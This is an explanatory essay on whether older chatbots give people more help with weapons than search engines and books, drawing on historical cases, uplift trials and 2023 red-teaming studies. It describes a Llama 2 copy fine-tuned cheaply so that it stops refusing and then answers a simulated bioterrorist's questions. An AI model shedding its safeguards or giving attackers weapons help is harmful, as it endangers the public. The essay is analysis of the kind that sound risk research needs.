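# What older language models add to web search and textbooks for dangerous tasks

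## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on many subjects, including dangerous ones like pathogens, poisons, explosives and hacking. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to find out whether these answers help anyone do harm. The question is hard because much dangerous knowledge was in print long before chatbots. A hazardous answer matters only if it gets someone further than a search engine, published papers and textbooks would have.

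A typical exchange in this dispute took place at a closed US Senate forum in September 2023. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, said his team had needed $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. He said the model then produced instructions for a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that anyone can find that information on the internet, according to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted.

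This argument predates language models. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, recalled that Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet in 1995, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, and set off a national debate about censorship. The argument has also changed little since 2023. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts shared chatbot transcripts that alarmed them. Google replied that an earlier version of its Gemini model had given out public information. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text is far from what a person would need to act.

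Both sides can be right about the same text, because an answer can be accurate without offering any advantage over a book. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, cited a Wall Street Journal finding that experts had judged some of ChatGPT's answers from the summer of 2025 to be accurate. Pearl still thought that reliable books were probably more dangerous for now, but had no measurement of whether the answers offered an advantage over them. Neither did Harris or Zuckerberg.

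### Why older models matter

An older model is a language model at least one generation behind the strongest available. As of December 2026, two generations fit this definition. The first consists of the models of 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 (March 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024) and Llama 3 (April 2024). The second consists of the models of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

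Some of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter their weights. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Once the weights are public, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

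If Llama 2 or its contemporaries already help an attacker, safeguards on a new model prevent less than they appear to, because the attacker can use an old one instead. But if the old models add nothing to web search and textbooks, their hazardous answers are weak evidence of danger, and similar answers from a newer model are not enough to show that it is dangerous.

Results about closed models, which run only on a company's own servers, are also relevant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that estimates open-weight models, which can be downloaded, are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open-weight model could give an attacker roughly as much help by 2026 as a closed model could in early 2025. The same paper calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

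Companies can withdraw an old closed model, but they often leave it running. When reporters from The New York Times asked Claude about a threat to agriculture, it refused and suggested switching to a previous version. Sanderford said that Anthropic had designed Claude to suggest this because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The older version nonetheless went into detail. Nobody had measured whether that detail would help an attacker.

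The newer of the two generations is the harder case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker result than finding it, and the difference depends largely on what the testers compared the model with.

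### The comparison

The internet-only baseline is what people achieve with search engines, papers, online textbooks and their own knowledge, but no language model. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block language models to measure this baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how one trial did so. Firewalls blocked all known language-model tools, including the summaries on search pages. Participants could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. They could not use email or messaging, because help from a knowledgeable friend would also have distorted the comparison.

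Uplift is the difference in performance between people with a model and comparable people on the internet-only baseline. Performance can mean a score, a time or a rate of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly calls for choosing the measure to fit a stated picture of the attacker. For a lone actor with low skill and few resources, uplift might mean finishing a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment, but that measure would be useless for a well-funded team.

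Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Uplift contributes to marginal risk but is not the same thing. A model may improve written plans in a trial but hardly change real-world risk, because a plan still has to be carried out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from intention through information to a physical agent and its release, with training, equipment and materials needed along the way. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. This figure is consistent with either low or high marginal risk, since better information changes little if hands-on skill is the bottleneck, but a model that can replace part of that skill would increase the number of capable people.

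The *International AI Safety Report* warns that if developers compare each model only with its predecessor, each increase in risk may look negligible while the total grows to an unacceptable level. Kapoor and colleagues, whom Peppin and colleagues cite for the term "marginal risk", proposed a six-step framework in 2024 for deciding what to compare a model with. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

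A novice is a participant with little or no training in the field that the trial tests, though each study sets its own criteria. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the organisers invited over 7,000 people and manually checked the degrees, coursework and language model experience of the more than 2,000 who registered. They did much of their recruiting through professors and university mailing lists, so a "novice" there may well be a capable student of another subject. Results about these novices may therefore not apply to terrorists.

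### Knowing, speed and success

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. The first is that the model "knows" a dangerous fact, which means only that it outputs the right answer when asked. The second is that it provides the fact faster than a search would. The third is that it enables someone to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

Claims about a model's knowledge, its effect on speed and its effect on success need different evidence. A quiz with an answer key can show whether a model gives correct answers. To show that it speeds people up, researchers have to time one group working with the model and another working without it. To show that it helps people complete a task they would otherwise fail, they have to give both groups the same task and count who finishes. Harris's demonstration with Llama 2 was only weak evidence of the model's knowledge, since a fluent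 recipe can be wrong. Zuckerberg's reply, even if true, meant only that the information was also available elsewhere. Neither man addressed whether the model helps people succeed.

A model with the relevant knowledge doesn't always save its user time. Models sometimes make things up, and a user who can't spot an invented answer either has to check it elsewhere or acts on it and fails. Saving time also doesn't always change whether the user succeeds. If a model cuts a weekend of reading to an hour, a determined person would have succeeded without it, while an impatient one might have given up. Trials with a deadline count people who run out of time as failures, so a model that only saves time can appear to give people an ability they lacked.

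The claim about success can be true even when every fact involved is public, so "it's all on the internet" doesn't settle the argument. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, listed what a language model can do that a search engine can't: combine knowledge from many sources, tailor it to a non-expert, and point out variables that the user did not know to ask about. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, experienced the last of these. He told The New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". His reaction illustrates the kind of help a chatbot can offer, but he is an expert, and there was no comparison with how he would have done using a search engine.

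Having the right document does not guarantee success either. Sandbrink gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and written protocols for one step of the group's weapons work, but still failed at that step. Sandbrink thinks a model that could give tailored help might have enabled him to succeed, while a sceptic would say the case shows that text is of little help.

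### Five kinds of task

A model may be good at one part of a project and useless at another, so the word "help" is too broad. Five kinds of task cover most of what the studies measure, and baking bread involves all five.

- Finding facts: at what temperature does yeast die?
- Combining sources means drawing scattered published information together into one usable answer. A baker has one recipe for rye flour, another for a fan oven and a page of advice on high altitude, and needs a single recipe for rye bread in a fan oven on a mountain.
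- Planning is choosing and ordering steps, materials and people to reach a goal, such as forty loaves by seven in the morning with two ovens and one assistant.
- Error correction is finding out why a procedure failed or would fail, and what to change. The loaf came out flat and dense. Was the yeast dead, the kitchen cold, or the dough in the tin too long?
- Bench work is the doing itself, in a laboratory or a kitchen: kneading the dough until it feels right, and shaping it without knocking the air out.

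Search engines are already good at finding facts, so a model can add little there. It seems more likely to help by combining sources and correcting errors, because no web page describes what went wrong with one particular baker's loaf. A test of laboratory troubleshooting asks about similarly specific problems. In Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, one of the researchers behind the test, says a typical question describes what the person has been growing, under which conditions and for how long, and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely cause.

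Bench work depends most on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and people usually learn by practice or from another person. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She told Matsakis that tacit knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile. She doubts that a model can replace it.

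Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, like a baker's feel for dough, and a chatbot probably won't help with it. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be put into words, but mostly nobody has bothered, such as using a little less water on humid days. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across several specialisms, as when a bakery relies on what the miller and the oven engineer each know. Sandbrink predicted that models would lower the barriers posed by the weak and communal kinds, but he called the risks in his paper still largely speculative.

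### Reading a trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 novices to two equal groups. One group attempts a task with the internet and a language model. The other, called the control group, attempts the same task without the model. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' results must be due to the model or chance. Suppose 6 of the 100 people in the control group succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 who have the model.

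The risk ratio is the model group's success rate divided by the other group's. "Risk" in statistics means the share of people to whom something happens, good or bad. Here the ratio is 12% divided by 6%, or 2, so the model group succeeded twice as often. The difference between the rates is 6 percentage points. It helps to have both figures because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 also has a ratio of 2, but a difference of only 0.1 percentage points.

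Chance could easily produce such a gap, though. Had a few people drawn different lots, the count might have been 8 against 10. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For a ratio, the usual method works with logarithms and begins with the standard error, a measure of how far chance tends to move the result:

standard error = √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/6 − 1/100) ≈ 0.48

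The 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 2. Converted back to ratios, it runs from about 0.8 to about 5.1. The 95% means that if the researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model makes no difference. The interval includes both 1 and a fivefold improvement, which would be alarming for a dangerous task, so the trial has not shown whether the model helps. "No significant uplift" is a correct description of such a result, but it doesn't mean that the model provides no uplift.

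The trial has too little statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the model doubles success from 6% to 12%, a trial with 100 people in each group has a power of only about 30%, so about seven in ten such trials would miss the doubling. To reach 80%, a common target, the researchers would need around 350 people in each group. With 1,000 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7, and chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation for the doubling. Low success rates make the problem worse because successes carry most of the information, and the invented trial had only 18 successes among its 200 participants.

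Adding participants makes a trial's result more precise, but it doesn't correct the error introduced when people in the control group use a commercial chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that they can do this at home, and that cash prizes for good performance give them a reason to. If a third of the control group did so and gained the full benefit, the group's expected success rate would rise from 6% to 8%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

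## What libraries and the web offered before chatbots

In 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how close a small country could get to a nuclear bomb using only published sources. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country problem", analysts' worry that an unknown number of further nations might get nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has posted redacted records of the experiment.

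The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified, which by then included two decades of work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors, and they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track.

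The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists took about three, working part-time. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The design was given a "hypothetical test", with no explosion, in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum mentions a critique of the design by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but censors blacked out so much of it that outsiders can't tell how serious the objections were.

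Nobody built the weapon, and the physicists never had to obtain the nuclear material for it. The National Security Archive still considers obtaining that material the biggest barrier to getting the bomb. The project estimated that the plants to produce the material would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff. Of the five kinds of task, the experiment tested finding facts, combining sources and planning on paper. It did not test bench work, and it tested error correction only for mistakes a physicist can find by calculation.

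When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment therefore showed that free information could take gifted specialists very far if they had years to work, but it didn't measure how far anyone else could get.

Livermore's history suggests that a paper design leaves out a lot. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, but its first two test devices failed. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, one of them did not knock down the tower it stood on. The designers were trying new materials and techniques, so this is an imperfect test of what documents can do. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and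 enough material for two weapons in 1982, but this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme.

### What the Justice Department counted

Making explosives takes far less than a national industry, and the US Congress has considered whether to restrict freely available information about how to do it. In 1995 the Senate passed Senator Feinstein's proposal to outlaw bomb recipes. In April 1996 House and Senate negotiators replaced it in the bill with an order for a study, which the US Department of Justice (1997) delivered a year later.

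The department's committee easily found bomb-making instructions. A "cursory search" of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. The FBI's explosives unit held about 48 more from the underground press, all easy to buy. A single website listed over 110 texts. Other material came from manuals for soldiers, farmers and road engineers, and some came from the popular press. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted copying his devices from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of a judge.

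These figures count titles, and the instructions in a title can be useless or can injure the person who follows them. In August 1996 a member of an online discussion group complained that he had followed a recipe posted there and "nearly blew my arms off". That same month, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned in a Massachusetts kitchen while following instructions from the internet.

The department had much less evidence about whether bombers actually used published instructions. Investigators often found manuals in bombers' homes, and in at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996 they recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet. The department called such finds strong circumstantial evidence that the suspects had used the texts. Even if they had, they might have succeeded without them, and nobody knows how many people owned the same manuals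 and never built anything. Bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted it had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

The department knew of no working nuclear device that anyone had built from published information. It did know of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970. Roughly half of them included sketches or phrases that their writers had taken from public sources, including thrillers, and this material made the threats more convincing.

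The department still concluded that bomb-making literature may play a significant role in helping people who want to commit such crimes. Congress eventually passed a law narrower than a ban on the recipes, so libraries could keep the books. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, teaching or distributing the information is a crime if the person intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it that way.

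### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons even though it had the same published science to draw on as anyone else, which suggests that free information was not enough. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a medical doctor and Seiichi Endo, the virologist who led the biological work.

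Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes its findings. In 1990 the cult drove trucks around two American naval bases, an airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying what it hoped was botulinum toxin. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but again no human seems to have been harmed.

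The cult sprayed its toxin even though it had good reason to know the toxin didn't work. Mice showed no effects from it, and a member who reportedly fell into a vat of it nearly drowned but never developed symptoms.

The simplest explanation for the cult's failure is poor materials. Bleek thinks it most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, partly because it avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that someone would trace the purchase. He adds that even with better strains, the group would probably have failed at growing them, protecting its own members or spreading the product.

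Another explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig said when he presented the study, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Endo was a scientist, but he had trained in the neighbouring field of virology, so he lacked that feel.

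The cult was also a poor place to do science. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please their guru, Shoko Asahara, and shelved the work several times because they feared the police. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame "unchecked fantastical thinking" and capricious leadership, among other things. That seems fair, given that the cult sent members to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine.

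Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such organisational problems are typical. She compared Aum with state programmes, including the huge Soviet and American ones, and concluded that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Whether people could use their knowledge depended on management, the organisation of work and the social environment. Secrecy added to the difficulty because it keeps people from sharing what they know. She later expanded the argument into a book of the same name, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. In the book she calls written documents "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge", since scientists constantly adjust their procedures and rarely write the changes down. Egert cites its example of a controversial influenza study that took a large team ten years of preparation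 and four of research, and was published as an eight-page article. When Aum moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost some of its know-how.

Bad organisation can't be the full explanation, though, because the same cult under the same guru did make a chemical weapon. Its two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig's explanation was that with chemical weapons a properly trained person can "follow the recipe". The study also found that the equipment and materials were easy to buy. This comparison within one group is about the best historical evidence that the value of written instructions depends on the field. But it covers only one group, and Bleek warns that Aum's failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, so a later group might do better.

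### Is information the main obstacle?

People who doubt that chatbots add much danger can build an argument on these cases:

1. Information on how to make such weapons is freely available.
2. Attacks with them are rare, and the ones that people attempt often fail.
3. If a lack of information were what mainly held attackers back, free information would have led to many successful attacks.
4. Therefore something else is the main obstacle.

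How much was already available depends on what counts as information. The Justice Department found complete instructions for explosives. The Livermore physicists found general science but no complete instructions for a nuclear bomb, and they needed about three years to turn that science into a design. In biology, if Ouagrham-Gormley is right, even a complete published procedure leaves out part of what a reader needs.

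The claim that attacks are rare holds for some weapons and not for others. Bombings in the United States were common and increasing, but Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. Aum's effort failed, but the letters of 2001 did put real anthrax in the post, so the claim that attacks "often fail" rests on one failure out of two. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures, alarmed in the 1990s, predicted a mass-casualty attack of some kind within five or ten years. They were wrong, which fits the argument but doesn't explain why they were wrong.

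The third premise is the weakest. Attacks might be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit them, in which case their rarity is little evidence of what stops those who do. Even if the conclusion is true, it is less reassuring than it seems, because lesser obstacles can matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all groups that try to make a weapon get the instructions right, and that one in fifty of those can carry them out. Then one group in a hundred succeeds. Practical skill is the main obstacle here, but a tool that gave every group correct instructions would double the number of successes if the groups it helped were as skilled as the rest. If they were less skilled, as seems likely, the increase would be smaller.

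The skill barrier can also change. Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to make a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably not to stop it. He also points out that equipment can replace tacit knowledge. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, whereas today a laboratory buys a machine. Ouagrham-Gormley, according to a summary of her views by George Mason University (2024), thinks new tools, including AI, don't remove the barrier because they create problems that require new expertise to solve. Both could be right about different techniques, and Eden asks in her review how anyone would find out.

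Public information may still be hard for someone of ordinary ability to find, judge and assemble, so a tool that does this work could help even if it reveals nothing new. Finding the information is probably the easiest of these steps. The Justice Department's committee found it easily in the 1990s, and OpenAI said in 2024 that dangerous material was easier to find online than it had expected.

Judging and combining sources are harder to dismiss. The man who nearly lost his arms had found a recipe but couldn't tell that it was a bad one. Livermore's physicists had the training to tell good sources from bad, but still took years to combine them. The US government seems to agree that this work has value. When it released the records of the experiment, it withheld the bibliography, although every item in it was an unclassified publication.

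Aum supports this reply less well. A knowledgeable adviser might have told Endo that his strains were harmless, and perhaps how to check. But the cult had already seen healthy mice and ignored them, and better advice probably wouldn't have reached Asahara through subordinates who flattered him.

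## 2023: claims that chatbots help, made without a comparison group

In 2023 AI companies and biosecurity researchers published the first claims that chatbots could judge and combine published sources on dangerous subjects. That work had taken Livermore's physicists years, and it looked like something a chatbot could do in minutes. None of the claims was based on a comparison between people with a chatbot and similar people with only the internet.

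OpenAI came closest to making a comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks and how the company tested for them. Testers researched a set of weapons-related questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and the research took less time with GPT-4. OpenAI also wrote in the card that access to GPT-4 is "an insufficient condition for proliferation", meaning that the model alone is not enough to obtain a weapon.

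These testers did save time, but they were not novices. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI had recruited people with research or industry experience in fields such as chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. An expert can quickly tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, so a novice might save less time. The testers also used early versions of GPT-4, which answered some requests that the released version refused. OpenAI said the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

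### An hour in a classroom

The most widely cited experiment of the year took place in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described it in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four and had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help untrained people cause a pandemic. Each group could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions, and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models.

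The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and pointed the groups to published laboratory protocols. They also suggested ways to get materials and outside help, and they seldom refused. The authors judged that an expert would have picked the same protocols, although the chatbots missed an important requirement for one of the viruses.

Soice and colleagues concluded that once researchers credibly identify agents that could cause a pandemic, language models will make them accessible to many people, including people with little laboratory experience. That condition matters, because they did not think any of the four viruses was a good candidate. They considered three unlikely to spread well enough and the fourth too hard to make.

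The exercise can't support this conclusion, because no group spent the same hour without chatbots. The students could also search the web on their own devices, so it is hard to tell what the chatbots contributed and what the students found themselves. The paper's methods section calls the study "a qualitative classroom exercise". The study relied on what each group reported at the end, with no detailed records.

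Adding three control groups in the same room, with search engines only, would have been easy, but it wouldn't have settled much. The most convincing result such a small trial could produce is that every group with chatbots writes a good plan and no other group does. But if the chatbots were useless and three of the six groups were simply abler, a random draw would still give the chatbots to exactly those three 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three groups from six.

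The students also had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol, a gap that more participants wouldn't fill. The authors saw "little need" for a walkthrough because the published instructions are so detailed. If they are right, the chatbots mainly helped by finding documents, which search engines also do well. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right that written procedures leave out much of what matters, the students were further from a working plan than the authors believed.

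### Knowledge that is not on Google

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive said that certain steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge that requires a high level of expertise and that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. At the hearing he called this "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks", according to The Washington Times (2023). People who say that a chatbot only repeats what is on the internet assume that the relevant knowledge is there.

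Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could fill in these steps. Amodei said they could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026.

Amodei's claim is stronger than OpenAI's, because it implies that someone with only the internet couldn't find the knowledge at all, however long they searched. But models learn mostly from text, so the knowledge might have come from journal articles behind a paywall, which any university student could already read, or from an obscure forum post that a search engine would never bring up. The model might also have inferred it by combining sources, which would be the most worrying possibility, since no library offers that. Amodei's testimony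 doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because he described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said the officials and researchers who had already been briefed all found the results disquieting.

Anthropic published a little more the next day. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, through a private interface without the monitoring that covers the public product. "Red teaming" means playing the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. In most areas the experts studied, models rarely produced accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert's level, but in some areas they did so often.

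In 2023, Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, and could also make new tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic had not measured either effect, and "small" was the opinion of people who had read the model's answers. The same post lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments that Anthropic still wanted to run. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that the company later ran small controlled studies.

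Outsiders couldn't check that opinion, because Anthropic treated the details as sensitive and declined to comment further on its findings when Matsakis wrote about them that November. Such secrecy is reasonable, since a list of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly would be useful to an attacker.

In December, Casagrande (2023) made some of the method public in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. To test models for Anthropic, his team wrote several dozen questions that covered the whole path to a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all of them correctly "at least sometimes", and some critical ones nearly every time. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, judged the models' troubleshooting advice for it to be at a postdoc's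 level.

"At least sometimes" is a low bar. Suppose that a model gets a certain question right only 20% of the time. The chance that it gets it right at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so the model would probably clear the bar, even though a person who asked once would get a wrong answer four times out of five. Errors also accumulate over a project. Anthropic pointed out that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information strung together. If someone needs ten pieces, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An expert would catch many of the errors, but a novice mostly wouldn't. Tests by experts are therefore much better evidence of what a model knows than of what a novice could do with it.

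Casagrande expected the errors to become rarer. His team also tested versions of the model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse on the questions, which is decent evidence that the models' knowledge was improving quickly. He thought a study in 2022 would probably have found a low risk, and one in 2024 might find models that truly help an attacker. But he told the senators that his red teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He thought nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out. RAND and OpenAI published the first trials with an internet-only group in early 2024.

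### How a chatbot might widen access

Sandbrink argued from history and from what language models can do, without running an experiment. He concluded that they could give more people access to capabilities that only a few have now. He contrasted language models with specialised AI tools for designing proteins and organisms, which might make the worst biological weapons worse. Each of his argument's four premises describes a separate way a model could help.

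Sandbrink first argues that some weapons programmes failed partly because their members did not know enough, and that a model can teach them. Aum's virologist, Endo, may not have appreciated the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which ChatGPT readily explained when Sandbrink asked in June 2023. He thinks a model might also have helped al-Qaeda's lead scientist, a food microbiologist who had to learn about unfamiliar pathogens. ChatGPT's answer is evidence that it had the knowledge, but it is much less clear that the knowledge would have saved Aum's programme, which Sandbrink acknowledges had other reasons for failing. He also leaves open whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects any better than a search engine did.

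The premise about planning is that models can suggest ways to obtain and use a biological agent. Sandbrink's main evidence for this was the MIT classroom exercise, which he noted had no control group.

His premise about laboratory work is that models could tailor instructions to the user and help when an experiment fails, eventually with images and video. He expected them to supply some kinds of tacit knowledge this way, but not physical skill. He added that if a chatbot makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more people may attempt it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't improve anyone's chance of success, and an encouraging video could have the same effect. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and about 18% with twenty. A trial that compares success rates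 would not detect this effect, because the researchers decide how many people make the attempt.

The last premise is that models may come to do much of the science themselves by directing laboratory robots, which Sandbrink expected only in the longer term. Robots would reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers and for large teams. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating many people in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

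These premises are independent, so the argument still holds if one of them is false. But each supports the argument only if attackers currently fail because they lack what the model would provide. Sandbrink gave historical examples of this but no measurements, and he called for studies that compare models with the internet.

### Llama 2 without its safeguards

In October 2023, a team that included two of the classroom study's authors published a study of open-weight models, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a bioterrorist who was open about his intentions, and tried to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The team chose this virus because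 most people now have some immunity to it, so even a real release would probably not start a pandemic.

Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, and could also search the web. The "Base" version was Meta's own chatbot. The "Spicy" version was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) to stop it from refusing requests. The team then fine-tuned Spicy again on virology papers.

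Base refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy tried to answer almost every one. The authors compared the participants' chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need to obtain the virus. Nobody gathered enough of it in one to three hours, though one participant came very close. When participants missed an item, the authors asked Spicy the right question themselves, and it supplied the answer each time.

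They also reported that Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". That condition is hard to meet, because a person who knows what to ask and which answers to discard is already nearly an expert. The participants wasted considerable time on facts and citations the models had made up.

The study compared two models but had no internet-only group. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more helpful than Base, which is unsurprising because Base kept refusing. The difference between them measures what Meta's safeguards blocked. Because every participant had both models and the web, the study does not show how much they could have done with the web alone.

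The study does support the claim that removing safeguards is cheap. The fine-tuning that produced Spicy cost about $200, while renting enough computing power to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million by the study's estimate.

Gopal and colleagues' main claim was about later models. They used Base's refusals to represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Anyone who has such a model's weights can remove the safeguards, as the developers of Spicy did. Future models will also know more and make fewer things up. Gopal and colleagues therefore concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models will give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards are. They proposed holding developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. They accepted that openly releasing existing models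 arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

They also responded to the objection that the information is already on the internet, arguing that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that the information was otherwise unattainable. Their argument is plausible and resembles Sandbrink's point about the number of attempts. But the study didn't test whether an afternoon with Llama 2 makes an attempt look more feasible than an afternoon with a search engine.

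The extrapolation from current models to later ones has no baseline. Llama 2 may have helped these participants more than a search engine would have, about as much, or less because they lost time to its errors. How much a model would have to improve before it gave real uplift depends on which of these is true.

### The audit and the reply

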